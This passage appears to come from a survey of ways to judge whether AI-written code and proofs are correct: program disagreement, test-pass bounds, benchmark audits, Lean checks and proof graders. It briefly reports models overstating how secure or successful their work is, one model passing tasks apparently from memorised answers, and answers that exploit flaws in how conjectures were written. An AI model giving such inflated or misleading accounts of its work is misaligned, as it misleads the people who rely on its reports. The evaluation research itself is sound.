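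Opus 5's low self-scores may come from a habit of answering in the 80s rather than from good judgement of its own work. It passed 96.8% of the tests overall, so such a habit would make it underrate itself. It also seems to have missed serious failures in its attempt at PHP, a large programming language. Opus 5 and Sol both gave themselves around 70 on that task, but Opus 5's official score was 7% and Sol's was 14.5%.

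Unlike the probabilities in the patch study, a self-score estimates how much of the specification a program meets, so a score of 86 does not mean an 86% chance that every test passes. The later prompt asked only "How well did you do?", which leaves the model to interpret the scale.

The change of direction is a problem for recalibration because a rule that subtracts 20 points, fitted to Opus 4.8, would have made Opus 5's scores less accurate. Some of the change could come from the prompts, since the earlier one asked for a score based on the model's "own sense of effort" and the later one did not. Either way, a team that switches to a new model or rewrites its prompt has to collect new outcomes and fit the rule again.

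Giving reviewers better evidence helps more than rewording the question. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, studied reviewers of patches by coding agents, including 154 attempts by GPT-5.4. With unchecked structured evidence, the reviewers caught more of the faulty patches but also rejected more of the good ones. GPT-5.2-Codex had similarly marked down both good and bad patches when told to look for bugs. When reviewers received the official test results instead, five out of six improved at both catching faulty patches and accepting good ones, and two correctly classified all 122 patches in the final comparison.

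Those reviewers had almost been given the answers, and official tests don't exist for a new problem, so Guo and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit. They also tried a substitute that uses automatic error checks and newly generated tests. It keeps a generated test only if the test fails on the original code, since a test that already passes there can't show that the patch fixed anything. They found that the main obstacle is still making such checks as reliable as the official tests.

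## Comparing several programs for the same task by running them

A user with no tests or reference solution can still ask a model for several programs and run them all on the same inputs. If two programs return different outputs and only one output can be correct, at least one program is wrong. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, worked out how much error a given amount of disagreement implies. This method runs the programs, whereas Bouchard and colleagues had a language model judge whether programs did the same thing.

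### Disagreement as a lower bound on error

Let A and B be two programs that a model writes independently for the same task, and let X be a random input of the kind the program would meet in ordinary use. Assume for now that each input has exactly one correct output, f(X). Then

incoherence: I = P( A(X) ≠ B(X) )

pointwise error: E = P( A(X) ≠ f(X) )

*Incoherence* is the chance that two sampled programs give different outputs on a sampled input. *Pointwise error* is the chance that a sampled program is wrong on a sampled input. Unlike pointwise error, incoherence can be measured without knowing the correct outputs.

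Incoherence is at most twice the error. If A and B are both correct on X, they both return f(X), so they agree. Whenever they disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. The chance that at least one of two things happens is no more than the sum of their chances, so

P( A(X) ≠ B(X) ) ≤ P( A(X) ≠ f(X) ) + P( B(X) ≠ f(X) ) = 2E.

The two terms in the sum are equal because the same model wrote both programs. The error is therefore at least half the incoherence.

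If seven of ten programs return 12 on one input and three return 15, two programs picked at random with replacement disagree with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the error on this input is at least half that, 0.21. The actual error is 0.3 if 12 is correct, 0.7 if 15 is correct and 1 if neither is. The bound is closer to the actual error when mistakes are rare. If 2% of programs are wrong and all of them return the same wrong value, two picks disagree 3.9% of the time, which implies an error of at least 1.96%.

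These quantities describe how well a model does on a task, so the user can't tell from them which of the ten programs to keep. Choosing the most common output works only if the correct output is more common than any wrong one. Pointwise error also differs from the probability that a program is unacceptable. A program that crashes only on empty lists may be wrong on 1% of inputs, but it still violates the specification.

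If the incoherence is 5%, two new programs have a 95% chance of agreeing on a new input, and the probability that n such comparisons all show agreement is 0.95ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 59. So if 59 comparisons show no disagreement, the user can conclude with 95% confidence that the incoherence is below 5%. This takes 118 programs, two for each comparison, which is a lot to generate for each task, so Valentin and colleagues generated a small pool of programs per task and reused it.

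Agreement among the programs puts no upper limit on the error, because incoherence gives only a lower bound. If all the programs contain the same bug, the incoherence is zero and the error can be anything up to 100%.

### Sixteen models on short Python tasks

Valentin and colleagues had 16 models write ten programs for each HumanEval task and for each of 426 MBPP tasks. They made 1,000 inputs per task by altering the benchmarks' test inputs, for example by adding 1 to a number or swapping two elements of a list. For each input, they compared the outputs of two programs picked at random from the ten. They measured the error separately, using the benchmarks' reference solutions.

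Averaged over the models, disagreement appeared on 69% of the MBPP tasks with any measured error and 66% of those in HumanEval. Valentin and colleagues describe this as detecting about two thirds of incorrect programs, but the percentages count tasks. The rates varied widely between models, as these results for HumanEval show:

| Model | Mean error | Mean incoherence | Faulty tasks detected | Mean error where incoherence was zero |
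|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.4% | 19.5% | 92% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 4.8% | 70% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-Coder R1 | 7.2% | 3.6% | 75% | 1.8% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 6.3% | 0.7% | 30% | 6.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 6.1% | 0.8% | 28% | 5.3% |
| *Mean of all 16* | *10.5%* | *5.6%* | *66%* | *4.7%* |

Agreement among all ten programs was evidence of correctness for Llama, whose mean error on those tasks was 2.6% instead of 21.4%. It was almost no evidence for Claude 4 Opus, because when that model made a mistake, it usually made the same one in all ten programs. Accuracy alone doesn't explain the difference, because DeepSeek's error was close to Claude's, yet the method detected 75% of DeepSeek's faulty tasks.

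Sampling more varied programs raises the detection rate. Increasing GPT-4o's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of tokens more random, from 0.2 to 1 raised the rate on MBPP from 54% to 81%. Generating 50 programs per task instead of 10 raised it from 72% to 81%, but increased the cost from about $9 to $44. Using 10,000 inputs instead of 100 raised it only from 68% to 74%. Running more inputs can't reveal a fault that no program in the pool has, and a fault that occurs in 5% of a model's programs is absent from about 60% of pools of ten.

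Disagreement tracked error more closely across models than across tasks within a single model. When Valentin and colleagues ranked the 16 models by the share of tasks with any disagreement and by the share with any error, the rank correlation between the two lists was 0.92 on MBPP and 0.94 on HumanEval. Across tasks within a single model, the rank correlation between incoherence and error averaged 0.56 on MBPP and 0.69 on HumanEval. Models that repeat their mistakes can look better than they are. On MBPP, Llama 4 Maverick had a lower mean incoherence than GPT-4o (6.8% against 11.2%) but a higher mean error (29.8% against 27.7%).

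### Tasks with more than one correct output

Suppose the task is to return any shortest path from A to D in a network, and the routes A–B–D and A–C–D are equally short. Half of a model's programs return the first route and half return the second. All of them are correct, but the incoherence is 0.5, so the inequality implies an error of at least 0.25. The proof fails at its first step, which assumes that two correct programs always agree.

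Valentin and colleagues assume each task has a single correct function and count any difference from it as an error. The inequality still holds under that definition, but the "error" includes acceptable outputs that differ from the reference. Their claim that the method produces no false positives depends on the same definition. The experiment couldn't have shown otherwise, because it also used the reference solutions to identify errors.

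Ordinary requests often leave this kind of freedom. A request to sort records by date may not specify the order of two records with the same date. Altering the inputs can create more freedom. For example, subtracting 10 from a length can make it negative, and two acceptable programs may treat a negative length differently if the task description doesn't cover it.

The fix is to check each output against the required property instead of comparing it with another output. For the shortest-path task, a checker confirms that the output starts at A, ends at D, uses only links that exist and is as short as possible. All shortest paths have the same length, which a slow but simple program can compute for small networks. Without that number, a user can still compare the lengths of valid paths from different programs, and if the lengths differ, the longer path is wrong.

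Let V(x, z) equal 1 if z is an acceptable output for input x, and 0 otherwise. The error becomes

E = P( V(X, A(X)) = 0 ),

which a user can estimate directly from the share of outputs that fail the check. This removes the factor of two and exposes shared bugs, because each output passes or fails by itself. Software engineers call the approach *property-based testing*. Its weakness is that someone has to write the properties. A check that covers only some of them can prove a program wrong, but a pass leaves the other requirements open.

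Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which introduces a coding benchmark, quotes a possible example from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0. The task is to write a faster version of a library that matches up the nodes of two networks so that their links correspond. Two networks can have many such matchings. The hidden checker compares the new library with the original on several points, including "mapping validity", which suggests it accepts any valid matching.

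Programs can also differ in ways that don't affect their output, such as function names. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool for the first version of Cognition's benchmark that uses a language model to adapt the tests to each solution's names and wording before they run. This lets more correct programs pass, but a bad edit could also let a faulty one pass, so the editing model's mistakes become part of the checker's error rate.

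### What a run of passed tests supports

Suppose a program passes n tests on random inputs. If it fails on a share q of such inputs, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3. After 100 passes and no failures, the failure rate is below about 3% with 95% confidence, and after 1,000 passes it is below about 0.3%. This is the same calculation that gave 59 comparisons above. The 95% describes the procedure: a program with a higher failure rate would fail at least one of the tests at least 95% of the time. Turning that into a probability for one program requires a base rate and Bayes' rule.

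A low failure rate may not be enough. A date program that goes wrong only on 29 February fails on one date in 1,461 and has about a 50% chance of passing 1,000 random tests. It takes nearly 4,400 random tests to have a 95% chance of catching the bug, but a tester who thinks of leap years needs only one test. Well-chosen tests can therefore reveal much more than random ones, but the 3/n rule doesn't apply to them because they don't show how often the program fails in ordinary use.

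The rule also assumes that the program was not chosen by its results on the tests. A coding agent often rewrites its program until the tests pass. Suppose it writes 20 versions with unrelated faults, each of which fails on 3% of inputs. Any one version has about a 5% chance of passing 100 random tests, but the chance that at least one of the 20 passes is 62%. Testing the final version on new inputs restores the guarantee.

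### The share of samples that pass

Tests can also produce a confidence estimate for a whole task. The user samples several programs, runs the tests on each one and takes the share that pass as the confidence in every program. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) did this with 20 samples per task and found an expected calibration error of almost zero for all three models it evaluated.

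That result follows arithmetically, because each task's estimate is the base rate among its own 20 programs. The estimate can't rank those programs, and anyone who has run the tests already knows which ones passed. It is more useful as a forecast for the next sample. If none of the 20 passes, the 3/n calculation puts the model's success rate on the task below about 14%.

Rakasi, Lalwani and colleagues (2026), in *When Uncertainty Isn't Enough*, compared the passing share with signals that take less compute, including the entropy of the token probabilities and the model's stated confidence. On three models of one to three billion parameters, the passing share's correlation with correctness was 0.84, 0.78 and 0.30. The other signals mostly did worse. The comparison gives the passing share an advantage, because tests determined both the share and correctness.

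Rakasi and colleagues then used the signals to decide when a model should try again. Retrying up to five times until the program passed the tests raised the share of HumanEval tasks solved by 6 to 26 percentage points. The same tests selected and scored the program, so this rule could hardly have lowered the share. Retrying when a probe of the model's internal state indicated uncertainty lowered the share by 3 to 10 points. The probe often led the model to replace a correct program with a wrong one.

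### Security as a missing requirement

A program can pass every test of its ordinary behaviour and still be unsafe. Python's pickle module, for example, saves data to a file and loads it again, but a malicious file can make it run commands. A program that loads users' files this way works on all normal files. Ten sampled programs may all use pickle and agree perfectly, so comparing them won't reveal the flaw. The 3/n rule doesn't help either, because it applies to inputs chosen at random, and an attacker can deliberately choose a harmful input, however rare it is in ordinary use.

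Siddiq and colleagues measured how often programs that work are also secure. They used 100 Python tasks, each designed to elicit a particular vulnerability, and 125 tasks that required patching a real vulnerability in an existing project. A program counted as secure if it passed the functional tests and withstood the benchmark's attack.

| Tasks | Model | Passed functional tests | Also secure | Secure share of those that passed |
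|---|---|---|---|---|
| New programs | GPT-4o-mini | 35.6% | 14.0% | 39% |
| New programs | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.0% | 16.8% | 31% |
| New programs | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 14.0% | 6.2% | 44% |
| Patches | GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 16.4% | 41% |
| Patches | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.1% | 11.4% | 41% |
| Patches | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 48.7% | 7.3% | 15% |

In all six rows, a program that passed the functional tests was more likely to be insecure than secure. These tasks concentrate on security problems, so the share of passing programs that are secure would probably be higher for ordinary programming. The patch results are still striking, because about 85% of the Qwen patches that passed the project's tests did not close the vulnerability they were meant to fix.

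The models overestimated how likely their code was to be secure. For the new programs, the average probability they gave of the code being secure was too high by about 24 percentage points for Gemini, 41 for Qwen and 46 for GPT-4o-mini. For the patches, it was too high by about 70 points for all three. Among GPT-4o-mini's patches, 83.6% were insecure, and for nearly all of those, the model had stated at least 80% confidence that the patch was secure.

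Removing the new programs that failed functional tests cut the expected calibration error by 31% to 39%. At least part of this improvement came from a higher base rate of secure programs among those that remained. However, the filter discarded 46% to 86% of the programs.

### Tests that reject correct programs

Failing a test suite can also be weak evidence that a program is wrong. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of the problems.

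In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the implementation that the description didn't mention. One problem was to fix a tool in pylint, a program that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, so they reject any solution that gives the function another name. In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description didn't ask for. For example, the tests for one problem in the mathematics library SymPy check fixes for three bugs, although the description mentions only one.

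The audit covered only problems that were hard for o3, so 59.4% isn't the rate for the whole benchmark. But the 82 flawed problems mean that at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated 5% to 10%, and its *SWE-bench Verified* page now carries the label "Flawed".

When a task's description omits details that its tests require, a model that passes may have seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning mentioned, from memory, the release of the Django web framework that introduced it.

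OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Many have overly strict tests, but some have tests that accept incomplete fixes, which human reviewers chose as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks.

This affects the results of Kaddour and colleagues, who drew their 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. Some patches they counted as failures were probably acceptable, which would make the agents look more overconfident than they were and could hide some of their ability to tell good patches from bad. These errors are unlikely to explain all the overconfidence. Even if the tests had wrongly rejected a good patch on 30 of the 100 tasks, the average estimate after an ordinary review would still be too high by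 8 points for GPT-5.2-Codex, 25 for Gemini and 4 for Claude.

### Asking whether a maintainer would merge the change

Software projects have requirements that a test suite rarely covers, such as following the project's conventions and leaving unrelated code alone. Maintainers apply these requirements when deciding whether to merge a change. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers from three projects review 296 patches by AI models, without telling them who had written each one. METR estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests. Some rejections were for poor code quality, but others were for breaking other code or failing to fix the reported problem.

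The estimate adjusts for the maintainers' inconsistency. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and they accepted only 68%. Whether a patch is accepted therefore depends partly on who reviews it and when, so "a maintainer would merge this" is less definite than "this passes the tests". The AI models also had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after feedback.

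For the FrontierCode benchmarks, maintainers write these judgements down as criteria to make them repeatable. Some criteria are tests, while a language model judges others. A solution scores zero if it fails a *blocking* criterion, one whose failure would stop a maintainer from merging the change. Lu and colleagues had each task's author check the criteria by writing a deliberately wrong solution and trying to get it accepted, then writing a valid but unusual solution to see whether it would be rejected.

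Such criteria can catch problems that comparing outputs would miss. One task asks for a new function, `LOG_WARNING`, to replace every warning message in a C++ project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly to the error stream. A blocking criterion rejects this solution. The result on the screen is identical, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING` sends its messages, the first line of such a warning would be separated from the rest.

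FrontierCode 2.0 has more criteria for requirements that the request doesn't state. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a parallel part, the solution has to fix both. Its creators also had to correct the projects' own work. In 80% of the tasks, their reference solution differs from the change the project merged, and in one case an auditing agent found a security hole in the merged version. A method that counts any difference from a reference solution as an error would inherit such mistakes.

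Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score, 45.5%, at the benchmark's release in October 2026. Cognition calculates the score as a weighted share of the criteria met, so it isn't the probability that a maintainer would merge a patch. A solution that fails any blocking criterion scores zero, and no solution can score more than 100%, so at least 45.5% of the model's solutions must have met all the blocking criteria.

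## Forecasts and machine-checked proofs for 100 open conjectures

Software can check every step of a mathematical proof, whereas a test suite covers only some of a program's inputs. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) used proof-checking software to help score a model's forecasts of its own success on unsolved problems. They asked OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra for 100 open conjectures, which are statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. All came from geometric analysis, which uses differential equations to study curved shapes. They asked for half to be little known and half to be familiar to specialists, and for the model to include only conjectures it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling. On 12 August 2026, the model gave each conjecture a probability, between 50% and 99%, that it would find a complete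 proof or a counterexample.

The model then worked on the list until 1 September, using web search, computation and several copies of itself in parallel. A separate copy had to check each claimed solution. The solutions that count as successes also have versions in Lean, a programming language for mathematics whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. The probabilities are forecasts made before the work, so they don't measure how likely a finished proof is to be right.

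### How 100 conjectures became 87

Eight of the conjectures were no longer open when the model made its forecasts. The model had solved two itself while preparing the list (L1 and L5, where L marks the lesser-known half), and mathematicians had already settled the other six. The model had wrongly described five of those six as open.

That left 92 conjectures, and the model produced answers to 11 of them. Two of the answers, to L2 and L30, took advantage of conditions missing from the written statements. Khaitan and colleagues removed both conjectures, along with three others that turned out not to be clear true-or-false questions. The main analysis covers the remaining 87 conjectures, of which the model solved nine. The table shows how each decision affects the results.

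| Conjectures included | Number | Solved | Mean forecast | Brier score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole list | 100 | 13 | 0.624 | 0.346 | 0.494 | 0.709 |
| Still open, L2 and L30 counted as solved | 92 | 11 | 0.615 | 0.347 | 0.495 | 0.660 |
| Still open, L2 and L30 counted as failures | 92 | 9 | 0.615 | 0.350 | 0.517 | 0.718 |
| *Main analysis* | *87* | *9* | *0.617* | *0.351* | *0.513* | *0.714* |

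The model looks about equally overconfident in every row. The AUROC is more sensitive, rising from 0.660 to 0.718 when L2 and L30 are counted as failures instead of successes, mainly because L30 had a forecast of 50%, the lowest allowed.

### Poor probabilities with some value as a ranking

The forecasts implied about 54 solutions among the 87 conjectures. The model's mean forecast was six times its success rate of 10.3%, a wider gap than for the coding agents reviewing their own patches. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by forecasting 50% for every conjecture or the 0.093 by forecasting 10.3% for every one.

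| Forecast | Conjectures | Mean forecast | Solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0 | 0% |

The success rate rises with the forecast, apart from the single conjecture in the top band. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures with forecasts of 75% or more (23.5%), compared with five of the other 70 (7.1%). That is a 3.3-fold difference, but it is based on only nine successes. If those nine were distributed at random among the 87 conjectures, at least four would be among those 17 about 7% of the time.

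The nine solutions amount to six separate results, because one argument settled L6 and L7, which concern the same magnetic problem, and another settled L8, L9 and L10. When Khaitan and colleagues resampled related conjectures as groups, the 95% interval for AUROC ran from 0.41 to 0.91, which includes the chance value of 0.5. They do not report how much effort the model spent on each conjecture. If it worked harder on the ones it rated highly, that extra effort would have made its forecasts more likely to come true.

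The way the model picked the list limits what the forecasts can show. No forecast is below 50%, and nearly half are between 50% and 59%, so they do little to rank the conjectures by likelihood of success. The model may be good at recognising hopeless problems, but the forecasts can't show this because it would have left those problems off the list. Its success rate on open conjectures in general is probably lower than 10%, since it picked ones it rated itself likely to solve.

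Recalibration would remove most of the overconfidence but improve the forecasts little otherwise. The model solved 3 of the 61 conjectures it rated below 70% and 6 of the 26 it rated higher. Replacing its forecasts with those two rates, 5% and 23%, lowers the Brier score to 0.086. This is only about 7% better than a constant forecast, even though the rates come from the same outcomes used to score them.

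Khaitan and colleagues trace much of the overconfidence to *reductions*, arguments showing that a conjecture would follow from some simpler statement. The model often treated a plausible reduction as nearly a proof. Its only 90% forecast in the main analysis was for a conjecture about a minimal hypersurface, which it reduced to a family of inequalities it could not prove. For L32, which it rated 85%, the model showed that the answer depends on the signs of two quantities. Lean accepted the proof of that reduction, but the signs remain unproved and the conjecture is still open.

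### What Lean establishes

Thirteen conjectures have Lean files, with about 13,000 lines in total. They are the nine successes, plus L2 and L30, and also L5 and L50, which the main analysis leaves out because they were already settled. None of the files skips a step, and the main theorems use only the three axioms that Lean users ordinarily accept, so a mistake in the reasoning is no longer a serious worry. Whether the model settled a conjecture still depends on whether the formal statement matches the intended conjecture and whether everything the proof assumes is true.

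The files make these assumptions because Mathlib, the formal mathematics library they build on, lacks large parts of geometric analysis. When a proof needs a missing fact, the file states it as a named hypothesis, and Lean checks that the conclusion follows from it. The files for L6 and L7 assume a compactness result, which guarantees that a sequence of better and better approximations has a limit. The file for L38 assumes a lemma from another paper. Eight of the nine successes assume at least one such hypothesis, while the file for L3 builds standard formulas into its definitions. Many of the assumed facts are well established, but a person still has to check that the file states them correctly and that they apply to the case.

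Khaitan and colleagues describe four of the files as essentially free of such assumptions. They are the ones for L2, L5, L30 and L50, so none belongs to the nine successes. L5 shows how strong this kind of evidence can be. The conjecture was that a certain weighted surface area is less than 2 for every convex body in any number of dimensions. For a cube with d dimensions and sides of length 2a, the weighted area is

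2d · e^(−a²/4) · erf(a/2)^(d−1),

where erf is a standard function from statistics. With d = 9 and a = 2.4, this comes to 18 × 0.237 × 0.472, or about 2.01. Anyone with a calculator can confirm that the conjecture is false.

### Two conjectures solved as written but not as intended

L2 concerns functions f of two variables that satisfy the equation

Σ f^ij w_ij = 0, where w = (det D²f)^a.

Here D²f is the matrix of second derivatives of f, det D²f is its determinant, f^ij are the entries of the inverse matrix, and w_ij are the second derivatives of w. The written statement was that, under certain conditions, f must be a quadratic polynomial whenever the number a lies outside the range from −2/3 to −1/3. This includes a = 0, where w is constant because any positive number to the power 0 is 1. The derivatives of w then vanish, and the equation becomes 0 = 0. Every function that meets the other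 conditions is therefore a solution, including ½(x² + y²) + x⁴, which is not quadratic. The model had refuted the statement as written, but the conjecture's proposers had meant to ask about values of a for which the equation restricts f.

L30 is a conjecture about varifolds, generalised surfaces that can have several layers or carry weights. The claim is that if a varifold of a certain type is close enough to a smooth minimal surface at a point, it must lie inside that surface nearby. The original conjecture requires the weights to be whole numbers, but the written version omits this. The model's counterexample adds parallel planes above a flat base, at heights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, with weights e⁻⁴, e⁻¹⁶, e⁻⁶⁴ and so on. The weights shrink so fast that the extra planes contribute very little near the point, although they come arbitrarily close to it. None of these weights is a whole number,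 so the intended conjecture remains open.

Lean correctly accepted both proofs, because both formal theorems are true. Of the 11 answers that the model produced after making its forecasts, nine settled the intended conjecture, so Lean's acceptance was a correct guide to the original question 82% of the time. Eleven cases are too few for a reliable rate, but both errors were in the formal statements rather than the proofs.

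### Translating formal statements back into English

Khaitan and colleagues used *back-translation* to look for mismatches between the Lean statements and the English ones. One model translated each Lean statement literally into English, with instructions not to fix any errors it saw. Another model compared the translation with the original English statement and listed differences, such as a missing condition or a changed conclusion.

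The check found two errors in an earlier draft. The file for L5 left out a change of scale, and this omission would have made one of the theorem's conditions meaningless. The file for L30 left out the clause saying that the weights in the counterexample are not whole numbers. Both errors were corrected, and the check rated all 13 pairs in the final version as faithful.

Those 13 pairs include L2 and L30. The omissions were already in the English statements, and comparing the English with the Lean can't reveal a condition that is missing from both. For L30, the check had even restored the clause that shows why the counterexample doesn't answer the original question.

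In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how often this kind of check is wrong. They collected 3,234 pairs of English requirements and formal statements in Lean and three similar languages. They made unfaithful pairs by altering one side, for instance by changing a number or negating a theorem. They also rewrote many faithful statements without changing their meaning, so a judge couldn't succeed just by noticing edits.

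A single model that saw both texts averaged 80% to 84% accuracy over faithful and unfaithful pairs, depending on the language. Back-translation raised this to 88% to 93%. It worked best when the translating model had not seen the requirement. Otherwise, the check missed more unfaithful statements, which is consistent with the translator reading the intended meaning into a faulty formula. The advantage depends on the judge, however. Gemini 3.7 Flash did almost as well by comparing the two texts directly, once it had a list of harmless rewrites.

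For Lean, the check accepted about 87% of the faithful statements and 12% of the unfaithful ones. Turning these rates into confidence also requires a base rate, the share of all statements that are faithful. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had an agent built on GPT-5.2 translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. Of the translations, 87.2% compiled, but two judging models accepted only 57.7% as faithful. Human reviewers found some of the rejected translations faithful and a few of the accepted ones unfaithful. Their reviews suggest that about 70% of the translations that compiled were faithful.

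If 70% of statements are faithful, passing the back-translation check would raise confidence in a given statement to about 95%. That figure is probably too high for subtle errors, because 44% of the unfaithful statements in Amster and colleagues' Lean collection were outright negations, which are easy to spot.

Newer models make far fewer translation errors. When GPT-5.2 judged translations of the same textbook statements by GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, it rejected 54 that Lean could read, but a closer review found translation errors in only four of them. Zhang and colleagues also flagged 18 of the 227 statements because they were false as written or had lost context when taken from the book. A better translator would still reproduce these faults, as with L2 and L30.

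### Formal specifications for programs

The same problem occurs with programs. Amster and colleagues give the example of a request to sort a list, where the formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains nothing out of order. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. Each of the 182 faulty program specifications in their collection had programs that passed formal verification.

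In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) tested model-written specifications by running them. They turned 581 programming-contest problems into tasks for Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, and checked whether each specification accepted correct outputs and rejected wrong ones. Their tests included inputs that contestants had designed to break each other's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems, while the other leading models did so for 51% to 58%. A language model acting as judge missed 26% of the failures that the tests found.

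Some specifications accepted wrong programs, and others rejected correct ones. For example, if the task is to find the first position of a number in a sorted list, a specification that allows any position where the number occurs would accept a wrong program. One that doesn't allow for the number being absent would reject a correct program. With the first kind of error, passing verification is no evidence that the program meets the missing requirement. The second kind mostly wastes effort.

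A model that sees the program while writing its specification may also copy the program's mistakes. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models a written requirement and a C program, without saying whether the program was correct. The models wrote a specification, and a verifier tried to prove that the program met it. They used 500 correct programs and 903 incorrect ones. The last column below applies Bayes' rule to the results, assuming that half of all programs are correct.

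| Model | Correct programs verified | Incorrect programs verified | Chance that a verified program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 25.2% | 3.7% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.6% | 7.6% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 14.6% | 9.2% | 61% |

These figures are far from certainty, although every verified program had a valid proof. In more than half of the false passes, the specification described the faulty program's behavior instead of the required behavior. In the rest, the specification was too weak to expose the fault. A failed proof was also poor evidence that a program was wrong, since most correct programs failed too. Only about a quarter of the incorrect programs received a specification that matched the requirement. The models ran without extended reasoning, so these results may understate what they can do.

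An incomplete specification can still help find bugs. *Intent Formalization* (2026) describes an experiment in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects.

### Proofs in ordinary prose

Most mathematicians write proofs in prose, and confidence in those proofs comes from the people or models that read them. These readers can notice when an answer exploits a badly worded question, which Lean can't do, but they can also miss a false step.

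Repeated reviews can provide a usable confidence signal. In *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna review answers to textbook exercises, most of which asked for proofs. The model reviewed each answer eight times, with access to a reference solution. Expert mathematicians then graded 600 of the answers without seeing the model's verdicts.

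| Reviews that found no error | Share of all answers | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 8 | 42.3% | 91.3% |
| 7 of 8 | 7.8% | 68.4% |
| 1 to 6 of 8 | 18.1% | 22.1% |
| 0 of 8 | 31.8% | 2.8% |

The acceptance rates in the last column, used as forecasts, have an AUROC of about 0.93 and a skill score of about 0.64. Forecasting success on an open conjecture is much harder because there is no finished proof to read and no reference solution.

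Fang and colleagues accepted an answer only if all eight reviews found no error. This rule rejects answers with seven favourable reviews, though experts approved about two thirds of them. Including those answers would raise the share accepted from 42% to 50%, but lower the share of accepted answers that experts approved from 91% to about 88%. Even with eight favourable reviews, an answer has nearly a one-in-ten chance of a serious error, presumably because the reviews miss some of the same errors. The experts weren't perfectly consistent either, as two of them agreed on 89.4% of the answers that both graded.

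A grader can rank systems well and still be unreliable on single proofs. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compared an automatic grader with human experts on answers from 14 models to problems in the style of the International Mathematical Olympiad. The average grades that the grader and the experts gave each model had a correlation of 0.96 on the easier problems and 0.93 on the harder ones. In a separate test, models sorted individual proofs into four grades, and the best model matched the experts' grade only 54% of the time.

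Averaging explains part of the difference. Each model's average covered 30 problems, so if a grader's errors on single proofs were independent and typically about 2 points out of 7, the error in the average would be about 0.4 points. Scoring every model too high by the same amount also leaves the correlation unchanged. Neither effect helps someone decide whether to trust a single proof.

The other part is that the automatic grader had reference solutions and marking guidelines, while the models sorting single proofs had neither. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of these materials on 435 proofs that experts had graded from 0 to 7. With a reference solution and a marking scheme, OpenAI's o3 was within one point of the experts on 76.5% of the proofs, and its grades were on average neither too high nor too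 low. Without them, it was within one point on 49.5%, and its grades were on average almost a point too high.

Models also have trouble grading proofs with planted errors. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) inserted mistakes into correct solutions to make 48 flawed ones. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with larger disagreements counting more. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The models they compared scored below 0.70 even with a reference solution and marking scheme, and no higher than 0.53 without them.

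*Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that cheap models graded proofs as accurately as leading ones when they had a reference solution. An open conjecture has no reference solution, so the better figures for prose graders don't apply to it. The closest evidence comes from *LemmaBench* (2026), which tests models on lemmas from recent research. Experts reviewed 44 proofs that a judging model had accepted and confirmed between 67% and 83% of them, depending on which model had written the proofs.

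## Sets of candidate outputs guaranteed to contain an acceptable one

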